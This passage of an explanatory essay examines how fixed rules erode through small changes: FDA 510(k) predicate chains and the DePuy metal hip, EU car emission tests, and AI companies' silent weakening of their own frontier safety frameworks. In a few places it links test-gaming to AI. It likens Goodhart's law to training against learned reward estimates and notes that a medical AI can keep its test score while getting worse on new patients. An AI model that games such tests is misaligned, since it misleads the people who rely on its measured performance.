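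Scalia's objection is stronger against the surveillance orders than against *MacPherson*, which involved no enacted text. It is also a good description of what went wrong with the bank limit. But going back to the text does not always settle the matter, because nobody can work out from the word "relevant" alone how many phone records are too many. Lynch looked up "investigation" in a dictionary, but he also needed the old cases about filing cabinets and money orders to show what lawyers had understood "relevant" to mean. He used those precedents to work out roughly where the limits of the fixed text were.

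Levi wanted judges to be less flexible with statutes than with their own rules. He argued that once a court had interpreted a statute, it should keep that interpretation and leave further change to the legislature. Otherwise, legislators could avoid hard decisions by waiting for judges to make them. Levi's approach would prevent a long series of small reinterpretations, but it would make the first interpretation very important. If the secret court had followed it after 2006, the court would have kept the interpretation that the Second Circuit later rejected.

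## How medical devices are approved by resemblance to earlier ones

Judges develop their own rules through comparisons like Cardozo's between a car and a coffee urn, and Congress wrote a similar kind of comparison into the law on medical devices. Since 1976 a company has been able to put most moderate-risk devices on the US market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called its predicate. Lawyers call this the 510(k) route, after the section of the law that requires companies to notify the FDA. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, and so may its own predicate, back to devices on sale before the law existed.

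A new device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use and technological characteristics as its predicate. If the characteristics differ, the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences don't raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The FDA then "clears" the device, which it distinguishes from "approving" it.

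Congress put low-risk products such as toothbrushes in class I, moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps in class II, and high-risk ones in class III. It intended class III devices to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. But some high-risk devices were already on sale in 1976, and Congress let new versions of them use the 510(k) route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for ending this arrangement. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device were still using it.

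From 2003 to 2007, the FDA reviewed more submissions for high-risk (class III) devices through the 510(k) route, which was the exception, than through premarket approval, which was the rule, if supplements to existing approvals are left out. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* cites government figures of 342 510(k) submissions for these devices and 217 original applications for premarket approval.

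### Why equivalence does not carry down the chain

A chain of comparisons would be harmless if each device were truly at least as safe as the one before it, because the last device would then be at least as safe as the first. But nobody can measure safety exactly, so in practice a reviewer can only find that two devices are too similar to tell apart.

Suppose that 3% of patients with a certain artificial hip need another operation within five years, and that the true figure for the next version is 3.5%. A trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If ten versions in a row are each worse by half a percentage point, 8% of patients with the last one will need another operation. A trial that compared the last version with the first would need only about 320 patients in each group. The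 total change is therefore much easier to detect than any single step, but only if someone makes that comparison.

A company can also cite different predicates for different features of a device, a practice critics call using a "split predicate". Parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous when combined in one implant.

The first device in the chain may also be a poor standard for safety, because the FDA never assessed many of the devices that were on sale before 1976. A company can also cite a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for the evidence behind 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were older than the law, and the FDA's database had no summary for six. The summaries for the remaining three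 mentioned laboratory tests without giving details, and none of the 11 came with clinical data.

### The DePuy hip

An artificial hip usually has a ball on a stem fixed in the thigh bone and a cup fixed in the pelvis. In the ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, both the ball and the lining of the cup were metal. The FDA cleared the device in July 2008 without a clinical study.

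Innolitics' *K080991* (2008), a copy of DePuy's summary for the FDA, lists seven equivalent devices, including two earlier ASR cups. Innolitics' *K040627* (2005) lists the equivalents for the first of those cups, and another Innolitics record lists them for the second.

| Cleared | Device | Earlier devices that DePuy cited |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | ASR Modular cup | DePuy's Pinnacle metal cups, a metal hip from Wright Medical, and DePuy's Ultima heads and sleeves |
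| January 2008 | ASR 300 cup | The 2005 ASR cup, a Pinnacle cup, and a Lunceford cup with a submission number from 1982 |
| July 2008 | ASR XL | Both ASR cups, larger sizes of the Wright Medical hip, the Ultima heads and sleeves, a sleeve adapter, and two stems |

The FDA (2005) took 17 months to clear the first ASR cup. Once that cup could serve as a predicate, the FDA (2008) cleared the second in 57 days.

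Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's full chain of predicates and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades, including 52 cups and 15 heads and sleeves. DePuy had justified the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large head by citing predicates, but no earlier device had combined all three, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Searcy Denney, a law firm that represents patients, describes the surface as porous, allowing bone to grow into it, in *How Did Metal-on-Metal Hips Ever Make it to Market?* (2013).

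The chain ended in the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, three metal hips from before 1976. Their makers had discontinued them long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips.

The ASR XL had the same problem. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips. Metal particles from the joint could also inflame surrounding tissue and enter the blood. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and began a worldwide recall in August 2010. By then about 93,000 people had received one of the ASR hips, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

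Comparing the ASR XL with the oldest hips in its chain would not have protected these patients, because it might well have looked no worse than those hips. A fixed reference is useful only if it is well chosen, and the right one here was the conventional hip that a surgeon would otherwise have used, which is the comparison the registries made. Ardaugh and his co-authors point out that the high failure rate was visible in the Australian data after nine months, so a clinical trial might have caught it. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the Australian registry's first report of high revision rates for the ASR to 2007, a year before the FDA cleared the XL.

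This was erosion by the first section's test. Congress had wanted clinical data for high-risk implants, but a temporary exception defeated that purpose, even though nobody had shown that these hips were safe. The Federal Reserve Board loosened its bank limit by reinterpreting an old phrase, whereas the FDA mostly left the exception in place. The agency did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

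### Do faults run in families?

The hip implant shows that a chain of predicates can go wrong, but a single case can't establish how often that happens. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Kadakia and colleagues compared devices by the recall history of their predicates, counting only class I recalls, the most serious kind. Devices cleared on a predicate with such a recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves.

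Product type probably explains some of this difference. Infusion pumps have many recalls, and the natural predicate for a new pump is an older pump, so a recalled pump would tend to have a recalled predicate even if it inherited no design fault. But counting only class I recalls leaves out some serious failures. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts the DePuy hip recall in class II, so that recall would not have counted.

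Defenders of the 510(k) route can cite *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 28,556 devices. Of the recalled devices, 97% had come through the 510(k) route, as most devices do. Devices with premarket approval had a hazard of recall (the rate of recall at any given time) 2.7 times that of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices worse. Heart valves and implanted defibrillators need premarket approval because they are dangerous when they fail, so they would have more serious recalls under any system.

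Small steps are also a concern in the stricter route, where a company can change an approved device through supplements to the original application, often without a new clinical trial. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind of recall. The supplements may not have caused the recalls, because companies may revise troublesome devices more often.

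### Replacing the route or repairing it

In July 2011, in a review requested by the FDA, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) route. The committee reasoned that comparing a new device with an older one could not show that the new one was safe and effective when nobody had shown this for the older one, and that adjusting the comparison would not help. It wanted a new system that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards, but left most of the design to the FDA. It did not claim that devices already on sale were generally unsafe.

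The FDA replied that it should improve the route rather than abolish it. The industry's main trade association objected that the committee would replace a familiar system with an untried one that nobody had yet specified. Manufacturers also argue that comparison with earlier devices lets them make steady improvements without paying for a trial each time. Without the route, the FDA would also have had trouble finding enough reviewers. Between 2003 and 2007 it received 13,199 submissions for class I and II devices through the 510(k) route, about 60 times the number of original applications for premarket approval.

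These are good arguments for devices such as thermometers and powered wheelchairs, whose faults usually show up quickly and whose owners can stop using them. They are much weaker for implants, which can take years to fail and can be removed only by surgery. Redberg, quoted in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), wanted randomised trials for high-risk devices, because even premarket approval does not always involve one. Requiring trials for that group would have covered the ASR XL without changing most of the 510(k) route.

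### Counting small changes together

The FDA uses a stricter comparison when a company changes its own device. The company must submit a new 510(k) before it sells a version with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or with a major change in intended use. Many changes are too small to require one, so if each version were compared only with the one just before it, a company could make any number of small changes without a new submission.

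FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends that a company compare each changed device with the version in its most recently cleared submission, and submit again once the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold. The guidance distinguishes this comparison from the one between a new device and its predicate.

Suppose the FDA cleared an infusion pump with an alarm that sounds 10 seconds after the tube becomes blocked, and that five extra seconds of delay could significantly affect safety. A software change delays the alarm to 11 seconds, a new sensor delays it to 12, and a cheaper speaker delays it to 13. The company has to make a new submission to the FDA when the delay reaches 15 seconds, even if the last change added only one second. A company that tries to make the pump much safer will probably need a new submission too, because the threshold covers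 significant effects in either direction.

Each clearance resets the baseline, so the company measures later changes from 15 seconds, but only after the FDA has considered the full five-second change at once. FDA guidance also asks the company to describe many of the smaller changes made since the last clearance, including some that would not have needed their own submission.

The company decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, much as Mulloy decided whether his own launch constraint still applied. It has to document its reasons, and FDA inspectors can ask to see them, but they might not ask until something has gone wrong. The guidance is not legally binding, although the regulation behind it is.

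Industry has resisted attempts to tighten this part of the system. Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes Related to Cleared* (2017) recounts that in 2011 the FDA tried to update its advice on modifications. Companies said the draft would greatly increase the number of submissions, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law. The FDA presented its 2017 version as a clarification that made no significant policy changes.

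### Approving an AI system's changes in advance

Developers of AI software may want to retrain it every few months, and a new submission each time would be slow. In 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without another submission. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updated a December 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission.

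Suppose a program finds 98% of the bleeds in a set of brain scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners as long as it still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in the same test set. A version that scores 94% fails, even if the previous version scored 95%. By approving the plan, the FDA explicitly accepts in advance a loss of up to three percentage points. This protection depends on the test set, because a program can keep its score on old scans while getting worse on the patients a hospital now treats.

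Congress also stopped these changes from extending the chain of predicates. Another company can cite only the version that the FDA cleared, not a later version made under the first company's plan. Before a competitor can rely on the retrained program, the FDA must review it as a device in its own right.

Few companies used the plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a plan in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that the FDA authorised in 2024. Most of those authorisations came before the final guidance of December 2024, so use may have risen since.

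Most AI devices still enter the market by resembling earlier devices. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, 96.2% of them through the 510(k) route. In 2024 the median predicate was only 2.2 years old, and at that pace a chain of predicates would gain four or five links in a decade. Companies cited 141 different devices as their main predicate that year, and 50 of those did not use AI.

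A predicate can be suitable even if it has no AI. If a program measures the heart on a scan, comparing it with older software that did the same job may reveal all that matters. The comparison is harder to defend when the job differs. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* examined 24 intensive-care devices cleared by the FDA through the 510(k) route and found three whose predicates were intended for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image.

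Some chains of AI devices have a better starting point than the hips did. A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device and no predicate can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the device on its own merits. Alshahrani found 40 such decisions for AI devices, and 22 of them created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices. But in 2024 the median De Novo review took 372 days, compared with 151 for a 510(k) clearance, so companies have a strong reason to look for a predicate first.

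National registries eventually compared the ASR with ordinary hip implants, which the FDA had not required. AI devices have little comparable evidence from patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found randomised trials for only six.

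## How European car emission tests lost touch with the road

European regulators put every new car through the same laboratory test, which gave them a fixed standard rather than the FDA's chain of comparisons. In 2009 the European Union (EU) limited the average CO2 that manufacturers' new cars could emit in that test, with a target of 130 grams per kilometre for 2015. The wording of the limit stayed the same, but the limit came to permit more CO2 on the road. In 2001 new cars emitted about 8% more CO2 in ordinary driving than in the test, and by the mid-2010s they emitted about 40% more.

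The test was a proxy for real driving, but its results stopped reflecting real driving as manufacturers optimised for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which also causes problems when developers train an AI model against a learned estimate of what people want.

### Twenty minutes on rollers

The old test, the New European Driving Cycle, predated the limit, and regulators had last amended it in the 1990s. According to What Car?'s *Car greenhouse gas emissions underestimated by a quarter*, a car ran on rollers for 20 minutes, covered seven miles and reached 75 mph only briefly. A car on rollers meets no wind, so the laboratory had to set the rollers to imitate the resistance of air and road. To find the right setting, the manufacturer took the car to a test track, accelerated to about 120 km/h, put it in neutral and measured how it slowed.

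This procedure left manufacturers many choices. *From Laboratory to Road* (2015), by the research group International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), lists the choice of track, the preparation of the tyres and the weather. Warm air, for example, is thinner than cold air and slows a coasting car less. In the laboratory, a manufacturer could start the test with a well-charged battery, so that the engine burnt less fuel to charge it, or fit early parts that differed from those in the cars it sold.

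*Vehicle emissions testing*, by the Committee on Climate Change, the UK's official climate advisers, adds that manufacturers could bake or shave the tyres to reduce friction and leave out heavy equipment such as the stereo. The rules permitted all of this. Manufacturers ran most of the tests themselves, and no authority checked the results on the road.

### What drivers wrote down

The evidence against the test came from drivers who tracked their own fuel use. Spritmonitor.de, a free German website launched in 2001, lets drivers record their mileage and the fuel they buy. A litre of petrol releases about the same amount of CO2 wherever an engine burns it, so researchers can calculate a car's emissions from these records. In 2012 the ICCT compared the records for 28,000 cars with the official figures.

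*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a later report in the series, covered about 1.3 million cars using data from 15 sources in eight countries, including fuel cards, company fleets and motoring magazines. The average gap across all sources was 8% in 2001, 40% in 2016 and 39% in 2017. The table shows the report's yearly estimates from Spritmonitor.de alone, with the gap calculated from the two averages.

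| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimated average on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
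| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The gap between test and road emissions never grew by more than about four percentage points in a year. With the average gap, a car that tested at exactly the 130-gram limit emitted about 153 grams on the road in 2009, when the EU adopted the limit, and about 178 in 2015. In practice, the limit had become 16% looser without any legislator voting to loosen it.

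People who keep fuel diaries may drive differently from people who don't, but if that difference stays roughly constant, it affects the size of each year's gap and not the trend. The diaries also agreed well with the German Mobility Panel, a survey designed to represent the whole population. Company cars had larger gaps than private ones, partly because their drivers have less reason to save fuel, but the gap grew in all 15 sources.

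### Where the gap came from

Worse driving does not explain why the gap grew. Spritmonitor.de users can describe their own driving style, and the ICCT found that the gap had widened for every style. Even the cars of drivers who called themselves economical emitted 29% more than their official figures in 2014. Falling official figures explain only part of the growth. They make any fixed difference larger as a percentage, but if the difference had stayed at its 2001 level of 15 grams, the gap would have reached only 12% by 2014.

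The timing suggests that manufacturers were responsible for the widening gap between test and road emissions. The gap grew by about 1.2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2008, and by 3 points a year between 2008 and 2015, as an emissions target approached. It tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model. It stopped growing after 2015, when manufacturers had met that target and the next was still years away. Tietge and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for the pause, including a fall in sales of diesel cars, which have larger gaps than petrol cars.

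The Committee on Climate Change's *Impact of real-world driving on emissions from UK cars and vans* (2015), a study by the ICCT and the consultancy Element Energy, estimated how much each cause contributed to the gap. As the ICCT summarises it, the gap grew from about 10% in 2002, when manufacturers barely exploited the track measurements, to about 35% in 2014. Leeway in the track measurements accounted for about a quarter of the 2014 gap, and leeway in the laboratory tests for more than half. About a tenth came from technologies such as stop-start systems, which save more fuel in the test than in traffic. Much of the rest came from equipment such as air conditioning, which the test ignored or undercounted.

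These shares are rough. The total matched the drivers' records, but that doesn't confirm how the study divided it. Tietge and colleagues also cite a 2016 analysis that attributed more than a third of the gap to the track measurements.

By the first section's test, most of this was erosion. The EU wanted to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and nobody had since found CO2 to be less harmful than previously thought. Official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, while emissions on the road fell by about 10%. The average buyer of a new car also spent about €400 a year more on fuel than expected from the official figures. The limit still did some good, because most of the reduction on the road came after the EU adopted it.

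### Why Volkswagen's software was different

In September 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise when they were being tested and to run their full pollution controls only then. The case concerned nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, rather than CO2. US and EU law both prohibited this kind of software, known as a defeat device, so Volkswagen had clearly broken the rules, unlike manufacturers that baked their tyres.

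Tuning an engine for the test can look similar to using a defeat device. *Checking actual CO2 emissions and actual fuel or energy consumption*, from CITA, an association of vehicle inspection bodies, attributes part of the CO2 gap to engine software and hardware manufacturers had tuned for the test. An engine tuned to save fuel at the test's speeds will still save fuel at those speeds on the road, whereas an engine with a defeat device behaves differently once the test is over, even at the same speed.

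Regulators can prosecute a company for using a defeat device, but the baked tyres complied with the rules. To stop lawful optimisation of this kind, regulators had to change the test.

### A new test and a meter in every car

In September 2017 the EU began replacing the old test with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which it required for all new cars a year later. The new test made official figures much more realistic. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used drivers' records for cars registered in 2018 and found that the gap between official and real-world figures was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one.

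Carmakers can optimise for a better test too, so the EU also arranged to keep measuring the gap between test results and fuel use on the road. Since 2021 every new car with a combustion engine has had to carry a meter that records its total fuel use and distance. Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to monitor the readings and assess how to use them to prevent the gap from growing, rather than to close it.

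The regulation also requires national authorities to check official figures by testing cars already in use, as the European Commission notes. The United States has done this for many years. In ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Uwe Tietge credits such independent testing for the much slower growth of the American gap between official and real-world fuel consumption.

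In March 2024, the Commission published its first results from the meters, covering cars registered in 2021. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* gives the figures for petrol and diesel cars. MLex's *Actual CO2 emissions from new EU passenger vehicles show discrepancies* (2024) gives the figure for plug-in hybrids, which run on both fuel and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains. Díaz and colleagues later analysed readings from about 8 million cars.

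| Type of car | Commission's first results, 2021 cars | Díaz and colleagues, 2021 cars | Díaz and colleagues, 2023 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 23.7% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| Diesel | 18.1% | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| Plug-in hybrid | About 250% | 265% | 401% |

The two estimates for 2021 petrol cars probably differ because the first sample was small. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* says the first sample covered 7.2% of the cars registered that year, whereas Díaz and colleagues had readings from about 42% of those with engines. They also weighted each model by its sales. Their sample for 2023 covered only 13%, and it showed a gap of 19.2% for petrol and diesel cars together, which would have been 22.9% without the weighting.

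The small rise since 2021 is therefore uncertain, though drivers' records show a similar rise, followed by a levelling off in 2024. Those records also have problems. e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports an earlier ICCT estimate of 14% for 2022, and the carmakers' association ACEA disputed that the data were representative. Díaz and colleagues now get 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023 from the same website of drivers' records.

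Official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by an estimated 15%. Almost all of the reduction on the road came from sales of battery electric cars. Excluding these cars, official emissions fell by 16% and emissions on the road fell by 1%.

### The plug-in hybrid formula

The much larger gap for plug-in hybrids comes mainly from the "utility factor" used to calculate their official emissions, which is the share of the distance that owners are assumed to drive on a charged battery. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. With a utility factor of 80%, its official figure is 30 grams. If its owner uses the battery for only 30% of the distance, it emits 105 grams, or 3.5 times as much.

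Regulators set the factor from the car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never plugs the car in. A manufacturer can benefit from this without preparing a special test car.

The Commission said the results confirmed that plug-in hybrids were not realising their potential, which suggests the problem lies partly in how people use them. The campaign group Transport & Environment blames the formula. Its director, William Todts, argues that these cars perform much like petrol cars on the road, EVMagz reports. The group expects two planned revisions of the utility factor, in 2025–2026 and 2027–2028, to reduce the gap to about 18%.

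Manufacturers could reasonably object that they designed their cars around a published formula, and that revising it raises the official emissions of the same cars. That is a good reason to give them notice, but not to keep the old factor. The official figure is supposed to measure how much CO2 the cars emit, and governments can encourage charging without assuming that it already happens. Díaz and colleagues recommend reviewing the factor regularly, since a single correction could become outdated too.

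### Who checks the meter?

Before the EU adopted the regulation, Transport & Environment argued that monitoring the gap without enforcement would not stop it from growing. But the regulation also requires the Commission to assess a stronger measure by 2026, a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's emissions for the gap starting in 2030. Díaz and colleagues want the adjustment to start as early as 2027, with stricter targets for manufacturers whose gap grows.

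This would make the meters far more useful but give manufacturers a reason to optimise for them. Manufacturers build the meters into their cars and have collected most of the readings. ICCT's *Avoiding a gap between certified and real-world CO2 emissions* describes tests in which meters on trucks under-reported fuel use by about 3.5%, and only the manufacturers could see how the trucks' computers had processed the signal. The error may have been unintentional, but if car meters had the same bias, a true gap of 19% would appear as about 15%, a difference more than twice the rise since 2021.

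A manufacturer could also influence which cars supply readings. Some cars transmit readings wirelessly, and Díaz and colleagues suspect that expensive models are overrepresented among these cars. Other readings come from repairs and, since 2023, from periodic inspections, if the owner consents. The inspections matter because national authorities collect those readings themselves. In September 2026 the European Environment Agency published a new dataset with readings from 22 member states and 58 manufacturers.

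The meters need an outside check, just as the laboratory test did. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, found that fuel-card records can be compared with the meter data. Drivers also still record their fuel use on Spritmonitor.de. These sources are less complete than the meters, but manufacturers currently gain nothing by influencing them. If regulators based fines on Spritmonitor.de, a manufacturer could pay the most careful drivers of its cars to join.

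## How AI companies revise their own safety frameworks

Unlike carmakers, who had to pass a regulators' test, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, called frontier models, largely write their own safety rules, judge for themselves whether a model complies, and can change the rules afterwards. They publish these rules in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

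A framework sets capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model count as dangerous. It also commits the company to testing whether a model has reached a threshold, and says what the company will do if it has. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until the model has stronger protection against misuse and theft.

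Companies have good reasons to revise these documents. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, but now they can browse the web and run code. However, the companies wrote the rules to bind themselves, so the first section's test gives more weight to the people the rules protect. Those people can object only to changes they know about. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul, and found that some commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification. Where a company published no list of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had weakened its commitments or adapted them to new circumstances.

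### Changes that companies did not mention

To measure this problem, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment was any statement in which the company bound itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu recorded whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, or moved it to another document, and also looked for new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Changing "will" to "may" counted, but rewording a sentence at the same strength did not.

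For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the company had announced the change. If the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without saying what had happened to it, the company had partially announced the change. Otherwise the change was silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

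strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for instance, Zhu counted 42 material changes. OpenAI had announced 18, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 24% by the lenient measure, or 57% by the strict one, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced.

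Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research shows how the coding works. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if someone had used it, or could use it, to produce AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, published in September 2025, requires that someone has already used the model this way, and says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu matched the two passages, judged the change material because it altered a threshold, and coded it as a weakening because the 2x figure had been removed. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels, but not that this one had become vaguer, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced, which counts as silent only under the strict reading.

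The 2020–2024 dates gave DeepMind's threshold a fixed reference. DeepMind could object that "e.g. 2x" was just an illustration, and Zhu's own rules say that changing an illustration is not material if the rule stays the same, but this objection does not cover the dates. Suppose AI progress runs 1.6 times as fast in 2025–2027 as in 2020–2024, then speeds up to 2.2 times the 2020–2024 rate. Progress is then more than twice as fast as in 2020–2024 but 38% faster than in the previous three years, which DeepMind could argue is not substantial.

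The table shows the eight revisions that came with an account from the company. The last column covers changes to existing commitments but leaves out new commitments.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share that weakened a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
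| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Of the 392 material changes, 64% were silent under the strict reading and 30% under the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. In one, it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In another, in June 2026, it replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

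Across all twelve revisions, 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, counting commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere as weakened. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

### How much the figures can support

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. That count would be too generous to the companies, because a new commitment can be much weaker than the one it accompanies, but companies were adding commitments as well as weakening existing ones. Zhu also coded any change that went in both directions as a weakening. Without those changes, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

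The difference between weakenings and strengthenings almost disappears under the lenient reading, at 33% against 30%, so companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change completely. But they were more likely to mention the subject without disclosing the change when they had weakened a commitment than when they had strengthened one.

Zhu considered whether the omissions could be accidental, like the detail Vaughan described being lost from summaries at NASA as they moved up the organisation. Accidental loss would explain why a changelog misses individual changes, but not why it would miss more weakenings than strengthenings. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organisations that show outsiders their formal rules but say less about how they relax them. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, as employees may prefer to write about the new safeguards they have built.

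Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first pass, and further runs of Claude models checked the coding. This is awkward because 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's revisions, although Anthropic's strict rates were close to the average. The models agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went. They agreed less well on whether the company had announced them, and two of the checks fell below the usual statistical threshold for even tentative conclusions.

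The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed changes, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because changes first coded as silent turned out to be partially announced. Both rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49%. Nobody has measured other regulated documents the same way, so it is unclear whether AI companies are worse than anyone else at describing their revisions.

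### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known commitment in any framework was Anthropic's promise to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

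Version 2.0 (October 2024) weakened this sentence. If a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. In the announcement, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

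Anthropic could defend that statement. The interim measures had to be as good as the ones they replaced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the general commitment in its opening lines, and it still said that Anthropic would pause training in one situation, when a new model matched one that needed stronger security and that security was not ready. But the general commitment does not specify what happens when safeguards are late, which is what Anthropic had changed.

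Anthropic was more open about some other changes. It keeps a public, annotated list of versions, and in the note for version 2.0 it admits finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the deadline to six months, which it said would avoid rushed testing. A few extra weeks would have covered the delay, so only the concern about rushed testing could justify the full extension.

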